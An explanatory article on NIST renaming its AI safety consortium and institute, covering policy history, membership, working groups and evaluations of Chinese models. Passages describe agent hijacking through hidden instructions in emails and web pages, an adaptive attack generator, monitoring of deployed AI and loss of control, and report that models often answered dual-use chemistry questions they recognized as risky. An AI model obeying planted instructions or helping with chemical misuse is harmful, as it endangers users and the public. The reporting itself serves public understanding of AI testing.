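# The renaming of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium

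## What the consortium is and what NIST announced in May 2026

The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium is a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that do joint research with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The consortium studies how to measure what AI systems can do, where they fail and what effects they have. NIST founded it in November 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). On 29 May 2026, NIST announced that it had renamed the consortium, extended its scope and opened it to new members.

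NIST said the consortium would "continue some of its previous work" but concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. Its efforts were to include building an "AI evaluation ecosystem", investing in science that uses AI, and promoting the use of American AI technology. The consortium had worked on evaluation from the start, but promoting a country's products is a different kind of work. Six task groups will do the work, on subjects ranging from draft standards for testing to chemical and biological security.

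In its formal notice the same day, NIST (2026) tied the change to a 2020 Act of Congress on AI, a January 2025 executive order by President Trump, and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Two months later, in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST wrote "much" of the previous work instead of "some" of it.

Any organization with relevant expertise, data, products or models to offer may send NIST a letter of interest, and there is no deadline. Foreign organizations may apply, but individuals may not. NIST expects to review applicants about twice a year. It screens them, then accepts those with complete letters in the order the letters arrived. AISIC brought together more than 280 organizations, according to NIST. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among them, along with state and local governments. Existing members do not have to reapply, but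 they must sign an amendment accepting the changes.

### What NIST does and why its guidelines matter

NIST was founded in 1901 and keeps official American time with atomic clocks. The National noted in its report on the renaming that NIST is widely credited with setting the country's standards for data encryption, mobile networks and the internet. Its less visible work includes calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and maintaining a public database of software vulnerabilities.

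It does not regulate AI companies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. AI developers share details of their models with the government by voluntary agreement. NIST's written guidance on AI is also voluntary. In its 2023 call for consortium members, NIST described its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system, as "a voluntary resource".

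Guidance of this kind gains influence when others adopt it, most often through a technical standard. NIST and its partners develop a method, then a private standards body's committees debate it and publish a version that an industry can agree on. NIST had this process in mind from the beginning. Its founding notice for the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), set as the first task developing guidelines and tools "to facilitate the evolution of industry standards". The renamed consortium is to help write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that NIST will give to private bodies to finish.

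A buyer such as the federal government can write a standard into a contract, and a supplier who falls short is then in breach, even if no law requires AI to meet that standard. NIST's AI testing unit has signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. NIST says the memorandum will support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement for USAi, a government platform through which agencies use AI models. Voluntary tests could therefore help decide which models civil servants use.

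The consortium has no authority over anyone, but its scope matters because its members help decide what to measure and how, and people who write standards and contracts tend to use measures that already exist.

### The consortium and the institute

Two bodies connected with NIST lost "safety" from their names a year apart, and they are easy to confuse.

The institute, a government unit, began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name on its official page. NIST lists among its duties voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose national security risks (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), and assessments of foreign systems. In 2026 it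 published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The consortium is a set of outside organizations, nearly all under contract to NIST. Members contribute technical staff, data, models, or workshop space, and work with NIST on methods that others can use. They do not evaluate particular models. The amended agreement includes a statement that members may use publicly to describe their role, part of which reads, "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

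The consortium and the institute were still closely linked at the start. NIST took applications to the consortium through the institute's web page, and the consortium's name contained the institute's. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, AISIC kept the institute's old name in its own for almost a year. It was due for a new name regardless of what anyone at NIST thought about safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* and The National both shortened the old name to "AI Safety Consortium", which obscures this by leaving out the word "Institute".

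This weakens any argument based only on the missing word, but it doesn't settle the question. Safety was also part of the consortium's stated purpose in 2023, when NIST founded it "in support of efforts to create safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". NIST also revised the consortium's scope, which a simple tidying-up of the name would not have required.

### Terms

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The statute that NIST cited as its authority in 2023 lets the laboratory provide its partner with staff, equipment and facilities but not money. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI, working with the institute under a CRADA, built DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions on a subject the government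 chose. Consortium members sign a CRADA based on a common template. Where the law bars an organization from signing one, NIST may admit it under a different agreement.

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something validly and repeatably. For AI the hard part is often to say what a number stands for, and DualChem shows why. Its makers wanted to study "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions and found them right about half the time, with the best at roughly 67 percent. But a count of right answers is not yet a measure of uplift, since it leaves out what a novice could have done with a textbook or a search engine. In November 2026 the institute put out draft practices for this problem, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked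 for public comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the administration now uses for AI.)

Another difficulty is that a model can score well on a published test because its training data included the questions. Scale withheld DualChem's data for that reason. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST has its own platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, for grading models on data unavailable elsewhere.

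TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks on whether a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. A system can meet its specification and still not suit its use. Suppose a hospital orders a transcription program that must get 95 percent of words right. A program that gets 96 percent right on the test recordings passes verification, but it fails validation if the words it misses are mostly drug names.

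A technical standard is a published set of requirements or methods that makers, buyers and testers agree to use. One example is NIST's proposed PS 2-25, a voluntary performance standard for the wood panels in floors and walls. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a digest of the consortium notice, lists it among related documents. Manufacturers don't have to follow a voluntary standard, but a builder who orders panels made to one can return any that fall short. Private bodies write most American standards. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many of these bodies, passed on NIST's call for consortium members the same day in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

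### Timeline

- 2 November 2023: NIST publishes the notice founding AISIC, three days after President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- January 2024: The consortium's work begins, by NIST's later account.
- February 2024: The consortium formally launches, with about 200 members.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump issues Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
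- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI; the unit stays within NIST, as slides by NIST (2025) confirm.
- July 2025: The administration publishes the AI Action Plan, which recommends a role for the consortium in a new measurement science for AI.
- 29 May 2026: NIST renames AISIC the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revises its scope and invites new members.
- August 2026: The month in which NIST expects the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest".
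- 29 September 2026: Trump issues Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Friesen, in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page from 2024 with later updates, cites as the reason for NASA's change of vocabulary.
- 30 September 2026: By this date NIST's topic page on AI, online since 2017, has the title *Super intelligence*.
- 12 October 2026: The institute's third name, CAISSI, is in use in the press, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
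- 20 October 2026: NIST updates the consortium's application page, which now invites work on "a measurement science for super intelligence"; the consortium itself is still the NIST AI Consortium.

### The question

NIST calls the May 2026 change an expansion, while FedScoop saw it as part of a continuing trend away from safety. It could also be read as little more than a change of name, as people had already read the change to the institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described that earlier change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

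Choosing between these readings requires knowing which changes affected only the wording and which altered the consortium's work, membership or rules.

Changes in wording are easy to trace, but their significance is easy to overstate. When NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, explained the call for members in May 2026, he spoke of encouraging "more extraordinary AI technological innovations" and of "harnessing the broader community's interests and capabilities". Both phrases come almost unchanged from the 2023 founding notice, where they appeared alongside managing the risks of AI and protecting the public. A reader who saw only the 2026 version might attribute them to a new administration.

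The consortium's rules are well documented because members sign them, but its work is much harder to follow. FedScoop reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and on the application page NIST promises the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. It is also unclear whether the consortium has been active recently. NIST called its collaborative research "ongoing" in the May notice, but in the July FAQs it expected activities to resume the following month. Outsiders can therefore mostly compare NIST's plans from 2023 with its plans from 2026, and have far less evidence of what the members did in between.

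## The original consortium, 2023 to early 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, several tasks to complete within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. NIST had to write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and another to NIST's advice on secure software. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the same period, it had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and help make testing environments available.

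NIST has no power to regulate, but its red-teaming guidelines could have carried more weight than its usual advice. The same order required companies developing the most powerful models to report how those models did in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the Commerce Department settled on a definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if most of the training data were biological sequences.

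The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and NIST called for consortium members the next day. In its press release, NIST (2023) described the consortium as "a core element" of the institute and said it expected to rely heavily on industry and others to carry out Biden's order.

NIST had run consortia before, and at a workshop for prospective members later that month, Jake Taylor, its senior adviser for critical and emerging technologies, gave several examples from biology. One was Genome in a Bottle, which characterizes human genomes so thoroughly that laboratories can use them as benchmarks. The slides, NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, present such partnerships as a way to work on "pre-competitive" problems, which rival companies share and gain little by solving separately.

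### The nine tasks

In its founding notice of 2 November, NIST made the consortium responsible for nine kinds of work. In shortened form, they were:

1. guidelines, tools and methods that could develop into industry standards for safe, secure and trustworthy AI
2. guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm
3. secure practices for developing generative AI, including "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that people could also turn to dangerous ends
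4. testing environments
5. methods and skills for red-teaming, and for machine learning that protects private data
6. guidance and tools for authenticating digital content
7. guidance on the skills that people who work with AI need, such as managing risks and testing systems
8. research on how people make sense of AI and deal with it in different settings
9. guidance on how the parties involved in an AI system, from its developers onward, depend on one another

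The first five items closely follow the instructions to NIST in Biden's order, in places almost word for word, and the sixth also comes from the order. Only the last three go beyond what he had asked NIST to write. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, he ended the instructions behind six of the nine items. This gave NIST a practical reason to rewrite the consortium's scope, but it doesn't explain why NIST made the particular changes it did.

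Safety was prominent in the notice, but "AI Safety" was only one of the 17 fields in which NIST sought expertise. The others included AI fairness, economic analysis and psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits).

### Who joined

NIST first asked for letters of interest by 2 December 2023 and ended up taking them for six weeks longer. The figures it has given since then, with two from members, are:

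- 15 January 2024: NIST has received more than 600 letters, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). (The page misdates the start of the period to November 2024.)
- 8 February 2024: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces the consortium. It has more than 200 members, according to UMD Right Now's *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety* (2024), a release from one of them, the University of Maryland.
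- 11 June 2024: NIST's chief AI adviser, Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, puts the number at more than 280.
- December 2024: NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* has more than 290, while a member company writes of 280.
- 27 March 2026: A slide by NIST (2026) has "290+ organizations".
- 29 May 2026: NIST returns to "more than 280" in announcing the new name.

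Nearly all the growth came in the four months after the launch, probably from letters NIST already had, since NIST was not accepting new ones. In December 2024 NIST expected to take applications again in 2025, but it did not do so until the renaming in May 2026.

The lower figure in the May 2026 announcement does not necessarily mean that members had left, because NIST appears to have reused a sentence of Tabassi's from 2024 with the same number. The 2024 sentence described the members' guidelines and standards as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". NIST replaced safety with measurement in the 2026 version, which described the consortium's work since 2023 as "laying a foundation for global AI metrology".

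NIST issued the first membership list in February 2024, with a little over 220 names. About half are businesses. They include most of the leading American AI developers of the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and the chipmaker NVIDIA, but also many companies that mainly use AI or advise on it, such as Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Visa, Mastercard, the big accounting firms, the tractor maker Deere and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids.

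Universities and their institutes were another large group, including Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and Wichita State's aviation research institute. Organized labor had one representative, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, which was a provisional member. Civil rights and privacy groups had more representatives, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. California and Kansas joined through their state technology offices.

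Industry was the consortium's largest group from the first day, and organizations that work mainly on the safety of advanced AI were a small minority. These included METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, was also a member. The consortium had foreign members from the start, including Canada's Cohere and Australia's Canva.

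### The working groups

At the November 2023 workshop, NIST proposed four working groups, on generative AI, synthetic content (text, images, sound or video that software has made or substantially altered), evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. By June 2024 there were five, which Tabassi lists as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source organization with people in all five, gives nearly the same list.

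Red-teaming, at first a topic within the evaluation group, now had its own group, but there was no group for society and technology. The work proposed for that area included putting the Risk Management Framework into practice, which may have continued elsewhere, but no group was obviously responsible any longer for the eighth task, on how people make sense of AI. The consortium had already shifted somewhat towards testing and security while Biden was president, probably because his deadlines were in those areas.

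Tabassi described the groups' role as to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order. NIST did publish something on the subject of each group:

- Risk management for generative AI: the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), the companion to the Risk Management Framework that Biden had ordered.
- Synthetic content: NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview of technical ways to make the origin of digital content visible.
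- Capability evaluations: draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1).
- Red-teaming: Dioptra, open-source software for testing how AI models respond to attacks.
- Safety and security: the companion on secure software (NIST SP 800-218A), which deals with threats to training data.

The groups' subjects match those of the documents, but that doesn't establish that the groups wrote any of them. In October 2024, NIST's director presented five products delivered under the order, including every item in this list except the synthetic content report (Locascio, 2024, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*). She credited them to two NIST units, the AI Innovation Lab and the AI Safety Institute, and mentioned the consortium on a later slide as one of several public-private partnerships.

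The timing also makes it unlikely that the consortium played a large role in the early drafts. NIST released drafts of the generative AI profile, the software companion and the synthetic content report for public comment in April 2024, two months after it announced the consortium's members. Members could have influenced the final versions, but so could anyone else who sent in comments.

It is harder to tell whether the consortium contributed to the misuse guidelines. In December 2024 its members presented work on how to evaluate chemical and biological misuse. The next month the institute issued a second draft of the guidelines, with long new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cybersecurity. The two are probably connected. But in its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST thanked more than 70 outside experts for commenting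 on the first draft, but it did not mention the consortium.

### The plenary of December 2024

The consortium's members met only online until December 2024, when they gathered at the University of Maryland for their first plenary. NIST dates the meeting to 7 December, a Saturday, but it more likely took place on Tuesday 3 December. Werner (2024) reported that date six days later in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, written for a member company that audits AI systems. Werner called the meeting a "member-only hybrid event", so some people presumably still took part online. TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI that the university runs jointly with George Washington University, hosted the meeting, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025).

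NIST described three pieces of work that members presented but did not say which groups had done them. One was a voluntary template for organizations to report how they assess and manage the risks covered by NIST's existing Generative AI Profile. This template is the most concrete product of the consortium's first year.

In the chemical and biological work, members studied how to find out whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They drew lessons about assessing a model's capabilities, threat modeling (working out who might do harm, and how) and test design. In May 2026, NIST announced that it was restarting the chemical and biological security group from the consortium's "previous incarnation", the only line of work it has expressly said it is resuming.

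Members also reported on safeguards for models that companies run on their own computers and offer as a service. The company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, which it cannot do once someone has downloaded a model and runs it privately. The members assessed why these safeguards are hard to get right and what to do next.

NIST's headline also mentions research priorities for 2025, but the article gives none, and only members could find out what the consortium planned to do next. The article lists the five existing subjects, which NIST by then called generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

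### How open the consortium was

In the founding notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The workshop slides two weeks later described an open and transparent approach "where possible". The FAQs, which NIST last updated in June 2025, kept the unqualified promise.

Given that promise, FedScoop's May 2026 complaint about unpublished meetings, goals and results is serious, but taken literally it goes too far. NIST published the nine tasks before the consortium had any members, and it published the membership list and an account of the plenary. By the time FedScoop wrote, NIST had also published at least two substantial pieces of work that came out of consortium meetings.

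NIST released the earlier of the two, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, in August 2025. It grew out of a January 2025 workshop where about 140 experts discussed AI agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to take actions instead of only producing text. These tools had no comprehensive classification, which made it hard for a developer to tell a customer what an agent could do, or for an outside researcher to report a fault. The participants came up with seven ways to sort the tools, for instance by what a tool does, how much harm it could do, and how easily someone can monitor it.

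NIST developed two of these into full schemes. One sorts tools by purpose: perceiving the environment, reasoning, or acting on it. The other combines what the agent may change with whether it can trust its surroundings. An agent that only reads web pages to write a research report can change little, but it works in an untrusted environment because a page may contain hidden instructions. An agent that writes code in a company's own repository can change a lot, but it works in a trusted environment. One that operates a computer freely, with internet access, can change a lot in an untrusted environment. NIST credited the consortium with helping shape both schemes, and people outside the government have used the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it and lists the consortium as its co-author.

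The other publication, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), is a report on monitoring AI systems after their release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. By far the largest was a consortium workshop with 157 participants. About 84 described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as working for organizations that deploy or distribute AI, and 39 as outside evaluators, and some chose more than one role.

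Consortium members influenced a NIST publication by helping to revise its categories of monitoring. The organizers asked participants to propose their own categories before showing them the NIST staff's draft, a sensible precaution because people tend to accept a finished list if they see it first. Participants then criticized the draft, and the staff revised it into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, runs without interruption, serves the people who use it, resists attack, complies with the rules, and has good or bad effects on a large scale.

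But FedScoop was right about records. According to Rao and colleagues, nobody recorded or transcribed the May 2025 workshop. Only the participants' notes in shared documents remain, which the staff sorted by theme and quoted in part. There is much less on the working groups. NIST summed up their first ten months in three short items about the plenary that don't show how often a group met, what its members disagreed about or whether NIST took its advice.

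There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. Companies are unlikely to discuss their products' weaknesses if competitors and reporters can read the minutes, and a detailed account of how to test for chemical weapons knowledge could help people seeking such weapons. NIST may also value the consortium partly for what members provide privately. Its March 2026 slides list the consortium's contract among the agreements that give its testing unit access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. NIST could still have published a list of meetings or a yearly summary of results.

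The two publications also show that members continued technical work planned under Biden until at least May 2025. One workshop took place in January 2025, the month Trump took office, and the other that May. Monitoring after release was one of the topics NIST proposed for the consortium in November 2023, and NIST published the results of both workshops under Trump. By March 2026, Rao and colleagues were calling the group "the NIST AI Consortium", two months before NIST formally gave it that name.

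## How the parent institute lost "safety" from its name in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of earlier actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. The White House had 180 days to write an action plan.

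Neither order closed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), but its staff had reason to worry. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) relayed press reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted people still on probation, usually in their first year, who made up most of the young institute's staff. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before. The administration had also left AISI out of an AI summit in Paris that month, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation.

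Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the institute had narrowly escaped the worst of the cuts by late May.

### Choosing the name

The word "safety" appears to have nearly stayed in the name. Two people familiar with the matter told Axios on 29 May 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as the institute.

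At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still described the institute as a place to take the question "Is this a safe model?", and added that the government would not regulate the answer (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). On 3 June he announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It isn't clear why "safety" was dropped in those last few days. But if Axios's source described the draft accurately, officials had roughly settled the center's duties while "safety" was still in its name, so little about those duties can be inferred from the final name.

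Lutnick gave two reasons for the change. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CIO Dive reported his second, practical reason, that the department would use its expertise to understand what AI systems can do and to "identify vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad".

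The grievance is hard to match to anything AISI had done. Its guidance was voluntary, and the one federal requirement that relied on NIST's guidance, that developers report their red-team results, ended when Biden's order was revoked in January. By June no AISI standard was limiting anyone. "Censorship" may refer to the government's work on misinformation and bias, which the administration targeted more directly in July.

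In February 2025, Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Meyer noted, said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-fueled disinformation. In his statement, Lutnick didn't list any subjects the American institute would drop, so the only way to find out what its name change meant is to compare its duties, and then its work, before and after the change.

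### The duties before and after

The center's page still carries the duties Lutnick gave it, in slightly updated wording. The table sets them against AISI's main activities.

| | AISI, until June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| National security | Chairs a testing taskforce of federal agencies | Keeps the taskforce; focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
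| Guidance | Reducing the risks of models; marking synthetic content | Measuring and improving the security of AI systems; helping industry write voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | Not a prominent aim | Looks for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems; tracks foreign competition |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied governments and their institutes | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology; seeks US dominance of standards |

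The first two rows show little change. The last two are new work with a national purpose rather than the old mission reworded. An institute's relationship with other governments changes when it lobbies against their rules as well as cooperating with them on testing.

The word "demonstrable" may also matter, because it leaves less room for dangers that nobody can yet show in a test, such as a future model escaping its operators' control. But the three risks NIST names are only examples, and the center has since moved closer to the subject of loss of control. In autumn 2026 it issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to a list of NIST news.

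NIST slides dated March 2026 suggest a larger shift in priorities than CAISI's official duties do. They list five focus areas for CAISI. The first is supporting the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy", and the others are promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing models for dangerous abilities is not on the list, although the slides that follow, which describe what CAISI was doing, are mostly about testing.

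### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the administration published the plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. It recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them, by NIST's count.

One recommendation is that NIST "convene the NIST AI Consortium to empower the collaborative establishment of new measurement science", which is meant to help people find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics to promote the development of AI".

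The plan used the name "NIST AI Consortium" ten months before NIST formally adopted it. This may have announced a decision, or it may just have avoided an awkward name, since the institute in the consortium's title no longer existed. The recommendation also gave the consortium's measurement work a new purpose. Measurement had been part of that work from the start, but the plan says it is meant to promote the development of AI, and the sentence mentions neither safety nor risk. By March 2026 NIST was listing a "re-envisioned" consortium among its next projects, and its announcement that May carried out the recommendation the White House had made the previous summer.

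A revised AI Risk Management Framework appears next to the consortium on the same slide. Under the plan, NIST is to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the framework. One of the framework's governance headings is about giving priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks, so deleting the reference would also delete the advice. In this case the administration named the subjects it wanted removed, as Britain had done.

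The revision has been slow, however. Eight months after the plan came out, NIST still listed the new framework as upcoming, and there has been no public sign of it since. Companies that use the framework are presumably still working from the January 2023 version, which contains those references.

The plan also gave NIST the job of building and updating evaluations related to national security, supporting the science of measuring AI, and examining leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Most of this work fell to CAISI.

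### What CAISI did under the new name

Much of the national security work continued. In November 2024, AISI had set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought together the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test models for dangers ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, is still online with the institute's old name, and in May 2026 NIST added a note that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies under CAISI.

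Another inherited project dealt with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. AISI published its first experiments in January 2025. NIST says the center built a replica of Google's office software for these tests and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It later added a system that generates attacks, keeps those that work best, and varies them again. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model. A fixed list of attacks can't measure this, and tends to make models look more secure than they would be against an attacker who adapts. NIST reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

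The agreements with developers also expanded. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from the Biden administration and gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. By March 2026, such agreements also let CAISI ignore a company's terms of service to attack its models, and share the results with the company in confidence. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Meyer recalled that Elon Musk's xAI had declined to join the government's AI safety work in 2024, so the renamed center gained a partner the institute had lacked.

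CAISI's partnership with Scale AI also began before the renaming, in February 2025, and continued after it. Its first product, the chemistry test DualChem, produced a finding about safety. Models often recognized that a question had both harmless and dangerous uses, and in most of those cases they answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency".

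The clearest change was in the center's reports on particular models. In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known reports are about Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, with a headline about their "shortcomings and risks", and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It also checked DeepSeek's models for Chinese Communist Party narratives, the kind of check the Action Plan had asked for, and reported that they advance them.

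These reports serve a national interest, but at least one is fairer than that purpose might suggest. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out in June 2026. CAISI rated its overall abilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

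NIST has also taken on work that has little to do with the dangers of AI. In spring 2026 it was arranging roundtables with the White House science office on what keeps hospitals, banks and schools from adopting AI. The aim was to plan CAISI evaluations that would "lower barriers" to adoption. A test that helps a hospital find the most accurate transcription program is useful and may well protect patients, but AISI was not founded to encourage AI adoption.

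### The dispute over publication

On 2 June 2026, four days after NIST renamed the consortium, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its subject is what the most advanced models could do in a cyberattack. In the Federal Register's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order has two main provisions on testing:

- A classified process will measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
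- Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. NIST's director only has to be consulted, and the NSA does not have to consult the director when deciding which models qualify. CAISI already had agreements giving it access to models before release and ran tests of hacking ability, so the order gave other agencies a job much like CAISI's.

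A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials and said that CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not deny the report when she replied to the *Journal*, and called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

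Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's concern for security and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that openness is also a competitive advantage. He said that published findings help outside researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's report on DeepSeek warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese software. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible", but did not ask for a return to the old mission or name.

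CAISI published again the following month, releasing the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain of another Chinese model, followed on 23 July. One of its tests measured how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These releases mean the reported ban was either partial or short-lived. Both reports were about Chinese models, so officials most likely wanted mainly to stop CAISI publishing on American ones, though nobody in the administration has said so.

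The model reports seem to have stopped after July. In a November story on ABC News, the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Budd had in fact asked in June. The quoted statement is slightly too broad, because the center has continued to issue guidance, including NIST's 24 November draft on measuring how much AI helps a novice. But NIST's news up to that date includes no evaluation of a particular model later than that of Kimi K3.

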